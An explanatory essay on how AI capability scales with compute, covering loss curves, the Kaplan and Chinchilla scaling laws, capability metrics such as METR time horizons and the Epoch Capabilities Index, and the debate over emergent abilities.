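# How far intelligence scales with computing resources

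## What it means for intelligence to scale with resources

Current artificial intelligence systems tend to get better when their developers put more resources into them. A language model (a program that learns to predict text and can then answer questions or write software) makes fewer errors if it trains for longer on more text, and it often solves harder problems when given longer to work on each one. Researchers call this relation between resources and performance scaling. People tend to conflate two questions about it: how much ability each extra unit of resources adds, and whether the gains stop at or near the level of human minds. Answering either requires defining some terms and deciding how to measure ability, which is the harder part.

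### The resources

Most of the resources can be measured as compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers use training compute once, to build a model. The model is a neural network, in effect an enormous formula, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers in that formula. The data are the text the model learns from, counted in tokens, each a word or part of one. Every token has to pass through the network, so adding parameters or data increases the compute needed for training.

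Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses each time it works on a problem. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), an analysis of how machines might surpass human-level intelligence, distinguishes between using it for depth, which speeds up a sequence of steps, and for breadth, which runs more computation in parallel.

Speed and the number of copies are resources too, and customers can already pay for both. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that buyers of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 can have it run 2.5 times faster for double the price. In an experiment described in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the same model coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days, each doing part of the work. They produced a prototype operating system that boots on a laptop.

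Better algorithms are not a resource in this sense, but they make the effect of resources harder to measure because they get the same result from fewer operations. Researchers who want to count both computing resources and algorithmic improvements use a measure called effective compute.

### Loss, power laws and logarithmic axes

Loss is the most direct measure of what training achieves. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.30 for one tenth, and zero for certainty. Averaging this over a large body of text gives a single number, and lower is better. Some loss will always remain because text is partly unpredictable (no amount of training reveals which name a novelist will pick for a new character). This is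 called the irreducible loss, and more resources can reduce only the rest.

The reducible part falls roughly as a power law, a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $E$ is the irreducible loss, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to real models. In an invented case where every tenfold increase in compute leaves 80% of the reducible loss, $\alpha$ is about 0.097. The reducible loss falls from 1.00 to 0.80, then 0.64, then 0.51. Halving it takes about 1,300 times the compute.

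On ordinary graph paper, this curve drops steeply and then runs almost flat, which makes the technology look as if it has stopped improving. On logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies by ten instead of adding a fixed amount, the same numbers form a straight line.

### Three ways to exceed a human mind

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many very general domains, and he distinguished three forms of it.

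Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. A mind running at a million times human speed would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system, including humanity's current institutions. It does best on problems with parts that can be solved in parallel and checked separately. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates the difference with a search for a fact on the internet. Someone running at ten times normal speed would find the fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person.

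The last form is quality superintelligence, a mind at least as fast as a human one and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom admitted that this idea is murky because nobody has observed an intelligence above the top of the human range, so he explained it by comparison. Its thinking would be as far above ours as ours is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Quality matters separately because restricting a machine's hardware does not necessarily restrict the quality of its thinking. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), which proposes limiting machines' memory and clock speed for safety, concedes that a machine held to human speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent.

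Bostrom also thought that the three forms might converge. He argued that each is directly good at different tasks, but any of them could in time build the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. That may be right, but indirect reach depends on what such systems would eventually build, whereas the question of how much ability a given resource provides is about direct reach.

Calling a system "qualitatively" more intelligent than humans requires a firmer basis than an analogy with animals. A workable test is whether the system can do something that humans could not do with any amount of extra time or any number of extra people. A machine that finds a proof in a minute does not pass this test if a thousand mathematicians could find the same proof in a century, though its speed may make it as useful as a large group of mathematicians.

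Taken literally, the test would count answers that people produced without understanding them. A computer program is a list of simple steps, so people with enough paper and time could reproduce any machine's output by carrying out those steps by hand. They could also try every possible answer in turn. The test therefore has to rule out both rote execution and blind search. People may use notes, libraries and ordinary tools, but they must reach the answer through their own understanding. Any evidence will be indirect, because nobody can convene unlimited people for unlimited time.

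A gain in speed can also look like a gain in quality. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) points out that if an agent and its surroundings speed up together, only the pace of their interaction changes. If only the agent speeds up, it can think more before each decision and decides better, so an observer may well call it more intelligent. Under the test, this counts as a gain in speed, because a human who could pause the surroundings to think would do as well.

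### What one unit of ability means

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, argues that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way. Researchers have since had to choose something to measure, and they use several scales whose units have little in common.

Loss has the cleanest unit, because a fall of 0.1 anywhere on the scale means that the model gives the right token about 10% more probability than before (on a geometric average). But loss only measures prediction. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares it to reaction time in people, which correlates weakly with intelligence, and someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as clever.

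Elo ratings, which come from chess, have an equally exact unit. If players A and B have ratings $S_A$ and $S_B$, then

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(S_B - S_A)/400}}$$

On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one, whether the players are beginners or champions. The zero point is arbitrary, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. The points also measure nothing beyond the chance of winning. The best chess engines never lose to people, but Lewis doubts that this makes them infinitely better at chess, since much of their advantage comes from never making a clear mistake.

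A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and one percentage point is one hundredth of that set. How much ability a point represents depends on which questions the designers included. *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* uses the example of FrontierMath, a collection of 300 hard mathematics problems, where a 20-point gain means 60 more problems solved. The same gain could mean that the model has become much better at mathematics or that it has learned one skill that 60 similar problems all needed. Even the ranking of models can depend on the mix of problems, because some models solve fewer of the easier problems than a rival but more of the hardest ones.

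The research group Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round the narrowness of single benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch fits all three quantities at once from a large table of results. It then sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. The score gain from one point varies by benchmark. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on the WeirdML benchmark and about 13 on ARC-AGI, although Epoch rates the two as equally difficult.

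METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses human time instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had skilled professionals attempt software tasks against the clock, from picking out a shell script in a list of file names (3 seconds) to speeding up a financial testing tool with specialised code (8 hours). They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted

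$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log h - \log t]\big)$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks lengthen. The fitted number $h$ is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which its chance of success is one half. The horizon is shorter for anyone who wants more reliability: at 80% success it was four to six times shorter.

The hours in METR's time horizons measure the difficulty of a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that they do not measure how long an AI can work alone. The estimates are based on people who were new to each task, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes such a person two hours. People who already know the work can be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some repairs to METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained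 it. METR also does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. The scale is therefore meant to exclude work that extra copies of an AI would make easy.

METR usually plots time horizons on a logarithmic axis, so progress is measured in doublings. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model could already do some of METR's hardest tasks. METR now calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

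The doublings also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty mostly does rise this way, but the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

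### Why the shape of the returns depends on the scale

AI ability has grown exponentially when measured by METR's time horizon, which is expressed in hours. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, reports that ability has risen linearly on that index. Epoch AI noted when it launched the index that 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so the two measures show much the same trend on different scales.

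To illustrate the consequences for returns to compute, suppose that each tenfold increase in compute doubles the time horizon and that the ECI exchange rate holds.

| Compute | Time horizon | Hours gained | ECI points gained | Hours gained per extra unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | – | – | – |
| 10 | 2 hours | 1 | 5 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 4 hours | 2 | 5 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 8 hours | 4 | 5 | 0.0044 |

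For the same four models, returns accelerate when measured in hours gained per tenfold increase in compute, stay constant when measured in ECI points per tenfold increase, and fall sharply when the gain is divided by the compute spent.

Lewis argues that none of these scales is the true one. Saying that ability is growing faster or slower requires an interval scale, on which one unit always means the same amount, as a degree Celsius does. Epoch AI calls its scale linear, meaning that a 10-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on it. But this depends on the logistic curve in the formula, which Epoch assumes has the same form for every benchmark. A differently shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. Hours are no better as a direct measure of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719.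 If ability were proportional to hours, that single update would have added more ability than all earlier progress in AI. Lewis suspects that the exponential growth in horizons arises largely because the time people need rises very steeply as a task gets harder for them.

Intelligence may not be a single quantity. The *ADELE technical blog* lists studies that variously found one, two or three factors underlying the abilities of language models. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* calls it "arguably quite objectionable" to put humans and AIs on one axis, because some tests are trivial for people but hard for models.

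Lewis's argument seems right, though limited in scope. It implies that whether returns are diminishing depends on the scale used, which is a reason to be suspicious of a bend in a chart. The argument doesn't affect claims that one model is better than another, or measurements of returns in a stated unit, such as the odds of winning a game or the money a customer will pay. The test for qualitative superiority also still works, because it depends on whether humans could ever do a certain thing, which can be judged without a scale.

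### The main positions

Some writers hold that returns continue well past the human level. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes human abilities as nowhere near a hard limit, and *From AGI to ASI* considers a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely. Others, including the computer scientist Ernest Davis, expect the returns to shrink. His review of Bostrom's book, excerpted in *Superintelligence 8*, disputes that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. A third view is that human understanding is already general, so machines can surpass it only in speed and memory. *Can Intelligence Explode?* makes a similar but conditional claim that if intelligence has an upper bound, minds beyond it differ only in how fast they run and how much information they have.

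## How training compute lowers prediction error

Researchers understand how compute affects loss better than any of the later steps that connect loss to ability. They can measure loss on small models using little compute, fit a formula to the results, and use it to estimate the loss of a much larger model before training it.

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) studied scaling before large language models existed. It tested networks trained on increasingly large portions of datasets for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four fields, the error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Theorists had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1, so extra data helped much less than expected. Better network designs reduced the error at every data size but did not make it fall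 faster as data grew.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how prediction error, or loss, changes with scale in the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. The experiments varied the number of parameters (from 768 to 1.5 billion), the amount of text (from 22 million to 23 billion tokens) and the compute. Loss followed a power law in each of the three when the other two were not limiting performance. The network's shape had little effect: changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. For ten times the compute, the paper recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much text.

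That advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, both should be about 3.2 times larger. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every category of the test collection, and it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions.

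Kaplan and colleagues went wrong partly because they used the same training length and schedule for every model, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to be. They also left the parameters that convert tokens into numbers out of their counts, although these make up a large share of a small model. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reproduced the disagreement just by counting parameters with and without them.

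### The formula and its constants

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula that most later work uses or tries to improve:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad C \approx 6ND$$

$L$ is the loss, $E$ the irreducible loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $C$ the training compute in FLOP. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The constants $A$ and $B$ set the size of these terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink.

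The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore took about $6 \times 70\text{ billion} \times 1.4\text{ trillion} \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

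$E$ is a property of the text, and the formula has no term for how well people predict text. A model's loss could therefore fall below the human level with no change in the formula at that point.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They did not have the original data, so they read 240 training runs off a published chart, using the colour of each dot to recover its loss. Their constants came out noticeably different:

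| Fit | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues (unrounded) | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The main cause was that the original team's fitting program stopped before it reached the best answer, as one of the team's lead authors later confirmed. The paper also rounded $\beta$ to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. The original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, which agrees with the other two methods in the original paper. The replication therefore changed the formula but strengthened the advice about how to divide compute between model size and training data.

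### What it costs to halve the loss

Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss to compute without any floor:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $C_c$ is a constant. Halving $L$ means multiplying $C$ by $2^{1/0.050} = 2^{20}$, or about 1.05 million.

The Chinchilla formula needs one more step, because a developer first has to divide the compute between parameters and text. With the best division, both of the reducible terms shrink at the same rate:

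$$L - E \;\propto\; C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

With the original constants, the exponent is 0.155, so halving the reducible loss takes about 88 times as much compute ($2^{1/0.155}$). With the replication's constants, the exponent is 0.178, and halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much.

The millionfold increase in compute is for halving the total loss, while the 49-fold increase is for halving only the reducible part, the loss above the floor. For Chinchilla's size and data, the original formula gives a loss of 1.921, of which 1.693 is the floor, 0.085 comes from limited size and 0.142 from limited text. Halving the reducible part would bring the total down to 1.807. Halving the total would bring it to 0.96, far below the floor, which is impossible under this formula with any amount of compute. If the formula holds, a million times Chinchilla's compute would lower the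 loss only to about 1.72.

Kaplan's figure describes how total loss fell over the range that Kaplan and his colleagues measured, when models were small and their loss was far above the floor. It does not predict how loss will fall for a model already close to the floor. The Chinchilla figure measures how much compute it takes to close half of the remaining gap to a perfect predictor, which is meaningful at any point on the curve.

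Much of the difference in exponents comes from including the floor. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving it out can make a fitted exponent less than half of what it should be. The two formulas even agree locally. At a total loss of about 2.5, the original Chinchilla formula has the same slope as Kaplan's, with 1% more compute lowering the total loss by 0.05%. Above that point its slope is steeper, and below it the curve flattens out. (This comparison is rough, because the two teams used different text and divided it into tokens differently.)

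The halving that takes less compute also improves predictions less. When loss falls from 6 to 3, the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct token rises from about 0.25% to 5%, a twentyfold gain. When Chinchilla's loss falls from 1.921 to 1.807, that probability rises by about 12% in relative terms.

### Whether this is poor scaling

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the scaling laws that persuaded AI companies to spend heavily are evidence of poor scaling. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, Kaplan's exponents imply that the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the parameters as the 13th and the data as the 11th. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow as a fixed power of its size, but in practice those powers rarely exceed 3. Ord thinks better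 algorithms do not solve this problem, because they divide the compute needed by a constant without changing the exponent.

Ord also objects, fairly, that the charts would make any power law look equally impressive. Their axes are logarithmic, and the plotting software stretches each one so that the line runs from corner to corner. Readers have to check the numbers on the axes to see that compute went up a millionfold while loss only halved.

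The figure of 20 depends heavily on Ord's definition of accuracy as one divided by total loss. This can never exceed one divided by $E$, so a model approaching perfect prediction will always seem to scale very badly on this measure. Ord treats the Chinchilla curve's bend away from a straight line as a sign of even worse scaling. That is true of total loss, but any curve with a floor bends this way, however quickly the reducible part falls. If accuracy is instead defined as one divided by the distance from the floor, the compute needed grows as roughly the sixth power of accuracy. That is still steep growth, so a weaker form of Ord's conclusion holds.

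Another reply is that nobody wants low prediction error for its own sake. Ord accepts much of this. He calls the scaling "poor but predictable" and allows that practical effects may scale much better than prediction error does. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, he says that prediction error may be a bad measure and that each halving of it came with tremendous improvements in what models could do.

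According to Ord, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Users noticed a large improvement each time. Kaplan's exponent implies that a 70-fold increase in compute lowers total loss by only 19%, while both sets of Chinchilla constants imply that it cuts reducible loss by about half. The second description seems closer to what users experienced, although two comparisons are weak evidence.

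Kaplan and colleagues suggested something similar in 2020 with a thought experiment. If someone adds a string of random tokens to every passage that a model has to predict, the average loss rises by a constant that no model can remove. Progress looks slower, even though the models have learned exactly as much as before. The gap between a model's loss and the lowest achievable loss would then be the more meaningful measure, and even a small reduction in that gap might greatly improve quality.

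Lower loss does not guarantee any particular ability. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that while average loss falls smoothly, performance on individual tasks may improve, level off or get worse. The reply to Ord shows that poor scaling of loss need not mean poor scaling of ability, but showing that ability does scale well requires separate evidence.

### Why the loss follows a power law

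A fitted curve is more trustworthy if someone can explain its shape, and researchers have several explanations that do not entirely agree.

The quantization model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, treats knowledge as a large collection of separate skills, or "quanta". Some are useful constantly (putting a full stop at the end of a sentence) and others hardly ever (continuing a proof in an obscure branch of algebra). A model learns the most useful ones first. Suppose the $k$-th most common skill matters in a share of predictions proportional to $k^{-(1+s)}$. After a model has learned the first $n$ skills, the loss from all the others is roughly

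$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+s)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-s}}{s}$$

which is a power law in $n$. If $s$ is one third, a model has to learn eight times as many skills to halve the remaining loss. Each new skill costs about the same as the last but comes up less often, so returns diminish even though the model never gets worse at learning.

Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) worked out the consequences for a model that predicts each token from the one before it and is simple enough to solve exactly. The uneven word frequencies produced the familiar scaling curves, and their predictions closely matched experiments on real text.

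One geometric explanation is that a network learns a function by filling in the gaps between examples. Halving the gaps takes twice as many examples if they lie along a line, four times as many if they are spread over a surface, and $2^d$ times as many in $d$ dimensions. Error therefore falls as a power of the number of examples, with a smaller exponent for data with more dimensions. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) credits Sharma and Kaplan with relating error to the dimension of the data in this way.

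According to both explanations, the power law in the loss comes from the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data has to contain a power law for the loss to follow one. They built a random network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links, generated sequences by moving at random along the links, and trained small transformers to predict the next point. No point was much more common than any other, and the sequences contained no power law of any kind. The loss still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.0 for parameters and 0.75 for data, and these fitted much better than an exponential curve.

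This shows that a power law in the data is unnecessary, but the structure of language can still affect how language models scale. When the same team trained models on progressively simpler imitations of English, the exponent for parameters changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

Other work in 2026 disagrees about what sets the exponents. Cagnetta and colleagues derive the data exponent from two properties of the text itself. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-c}$. The uncertainty about the next token also shrinks as a reader sees more of the preceding text, approaching its limit as $n^{-g}$. A model trained on $D$ tokens can detect a link only if it stands out from sampling noise, which is about $D^{-1/2}$. The longest useful context therefore grows as $D^{1/(2c)}$, and substituting this into the formula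 for uncertainty gives

$$L - E \;\propto\; D^{-g/(2c)}$$

The team calculated this exponent from $g$ and $c$, without fitting a scaling curve. They measured both on a collection of children's stories and on Wikipedia articles, and the predicted slopes closely matched those of models they trained on each. So far the theory covers only models limited by data, on fairly small collections of text.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that the exponents barely depend on the text. They attribute the data exponent to softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, because training slows in a characteristic way as those probabilities become more definite. They attribute the effect of size to networks storing more concepts than they can keep separate, and to successive layers mostly averaging out one another's errors. Together these give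 exponents of one third for data, one third for parameters and one sixth for compute, so halving the reducible loss takes $2^6 = 64$ times the compute.

The 64-fold figure falls between the 49 and 88 of the two Chinchilla fits, and existing data are not precise enough to distinguish a universal exponent of one sixth from one that happens to be close to it. If the text determines the exponents, developers might get steeper returns by choosing better text. If Liu and Gore are right, better text lowers the error curve without making it steeper, and steeper returns would require a different kind of network or training.

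### When text runs short

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model always has new text to train on. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that more compute in initial training was still improving models. The summary of Ord's 2025 interview therefore seems too strong in saying that simply enlarging this stage "petered out in 2024" as high-quality text became scarce. But developers increasingly have to consider reusing text.

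Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, explain why the standard formula cannot tell them what will happen. It does not distinguish between reading a trillion different tokens and reading the same hundred billion ten times. It also implies that a larger model is always better, whereas a large model with little data may memorise it and do worse on anything new. And it predicts infinite loss for a model with no data, when such a model would really just be guessing. Their replacement is

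$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = a\,N^{-\alpha} + b\,T^{-\beta} + c\,N^{\gamma} D^{-\delta}$$

$L_0$ is the loss from guessing tokens at random, about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. $T$ counts all the tokens read, including repeats, and $D$ now counts only distinct tokens. The lower-case letters and the exponents are constants to fit. The last term represents memorisation, which worsens with more parameters and less distinct text. When fresh text is plentiful, the formula behaves like Chinchilla's.

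Bryant and Liu tested their formula on four sets of their own experiments, including some on image recognition and short stories, and on five published collections of language-model runs. They set aside the runs with the most compute or the most data and used each formula to predict their results. Bryant and Liu's formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 comparisons with five other formulas.

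The new formula implies that there is a best model size for a fixed stock of text. Larger models do worse even with unlimited compute, and the lowest loss any model can reach is higher than $E$. Rereading the text still helps because it lowers the middle term. As text becomes more expensive relative to compute, it becomes better to use a smaller collection and repeat it more times.

Liu and Gore are more optimistic. They think the number of training steps limits pretraining, rather than the supply of distinct text, so training repeatedly on a large and varied enough collection could keep lowering loss. Both accounts hold that repeating text has some benefit, but they differ over how soon memorisation outweighs it. Bryant and Liu's account is the safer guide for now because they have experiments on repeated data, though most of those used small models.

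### Why larger models keep rare skills

In the Chinchilla formula, more training text cannot fully make up for a model's small size. With the original constants, a model with one billion parameters and unlimited text would reach a loss of about 2.05, still worse than Chinchilla's 1.92. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) investigates what small models are missing.

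The researchers first trained networks of different widths on an artificial problem made up of 32 tasks, some common and some rare, which each network learned at once. Every network was capable of learning any of the tasks, but the narrow ones learned only the common tasks, even after ten times as much training. The researchers then withheld a rare task for long stretches between practice periods. A narrow network learned a little of the rare task each time it returned, then lost it while practising the common tasks, because both relied on the same parameters. A wide network had already mastered the common tasks and had little left to adjust for them, so it kept what it had learned about the rare task and added to it the next time.

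The same thing happened in real language models. The team inserted new tasks into ordinary text at chosen frequencies, then trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on it. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex, and in those models training on one task interfered less with the others.

This fits the quantization model well and helps explain why small reductions in loss can matter. A skill that matters in one prediction out of a million hardly affects average loss, but a specialist might need exactly that skill. Since the small networks could represent the rare tasks, a developer who wants one particular skill may be able to get it with less compute by training a small model on it directly.

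### How far the curves can be trusted

Scaling laws are curves fitted to past experiments and used mainly to predict results outside the range of those experiments. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined how tightly the data constrain those predictions. They fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to four published collections of training runs, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each collection. Depending on the collection, the most pessimistic curve predicted that reaching the same loss would take 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic curve did.

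Part of this spread comes from the standard fitting method, which often stops before reaching the best fit. Better fitting would narrow the spread but not remove it. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were within 1% of the best possible fit but still differed by a factor of about 75.

The choice of formula also affects the predictions. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training, measurement and fitting could lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers left out details needed to check their conclusions. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's formula with the earlier one by Kaplan and colleagues, which does not simply add the effects of model size and data. The combined formula cut the error of the most distant predictions to about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's with one selection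 of training runs, but made hardly any difference with the full set.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and found that its advice on dividing compute between parameters and text still held. That advice depends on how the two reducible terms compare. A forecast of the loss itself is less robust because it also depends on getting the floor and exponents right.

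The laws have already held past one predicted breaking point. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that, under their rules, the amount of training text would grow too slowly to reach the loss they predicted. They calculated that the laws would break down at or before roughly $10^{24}$ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. By Ord's figures, GPT-4 used about 20 times that much. The contradiction arose largely because they advised spending most new compute on parameters. It almost disappears if data grow in step with parameters, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend.

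The floor, $E$, is harder to settle because observing it directly would take a perfect predictor. Researchers instead infer it from how the curve bends. The two Chinchilla fits, which rely on largely the same training runs, give values of 1.69 and 1.82. The difference is more than half of Chinchilla's reducible loss under the original fit, so even for this heavily studied model, researchers do not know to within a factor of about 1.5 how much avoidable error was left.

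## From lower error to new abilities

Developers can use scaling laws to forecast a language model's loss, but they have had far less success in forecasting when a model will be able to do the tasks people want it for, such as balancing accounts, repairing software or proving theorems.

### Sudden abilities and strict scoring

Wei, Tay and colleagues started a long dispute with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted it. They listed dozens of cases. On a set of short arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and then accuracy climbed steeply. If abilities do appear this abruptly, researchers cannot predict them from a smoothly falling loss.

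Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the tests. On BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches the reference answer, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first.

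Addition makes the effect easy to see. The sum of 47,281 and 38,564 is 85,845. A model that answers 85,945 has four of the five digits right, but under exact matching it scores zero. Suppose a model gets each digit right with probability $q$, independently of the others, so that it gets the whole sum right with probability $q^5$. Now imagine five models, each with ten times the training compute of the one before:

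| Compute | Digits right | Whole sums right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.008% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 55% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 77% |

Accuracy per digit rises by 20 points from each model to the next, while the share of correct sums stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the jump further. With only 100 sums, the first two models would probably both score zero and look the same as a model that can't do any arithmetic.

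Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When they regraded GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the improvement became gradual, and with more test questions even the small models scored above chance. By choosing a strict enough score, they also produced apparent emergence in image networks, where nobody had reported any.

Many jumps do come from all-or-nothing scoring, but the practical problem remains. An accountant has no use for a sum with four correct digits out of five, so the steep curve, which counts only fully correct answers, describes the model's usefulness. Someone who tracked accuracy per digit could have seen the jump coming, but this only works for abilities that people have already thought to test and score partially.

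Some jumps in ability also remain when the scoring is less strict. Du, Zeng and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), trained models of various sizes on the same text. Models with equal loss did about equally well on tasks, whatever their size. On several tasks, including exam questions and school mathematics, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold. The threshold remained when the team used a score that gives partial credit for confidence in the right answer.

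Average performance can improve smoothly even when individual abilities appear suddenly. One commenter in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a LessWrong discussion of the dispute, described progress as "made out of stacked sigmoids", meaning many S-shaped curves added together. The quantization model of loss has the same structure. A model may acquire each skill fairly abruptly, but there are so many skills that their total looks smooth.

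### Predicting scores from training runs

If the jumps come from scoring, a good enough formula should convert loss into task scores. The usual formula is the S-shaped logistic curve. In 2026, Hu and colleagues tested it on 66 tasks, supplying the true loss at each point so that the curve only had to convert loss into accuracy. Its predictions were off by 3.56 percentage points on average.

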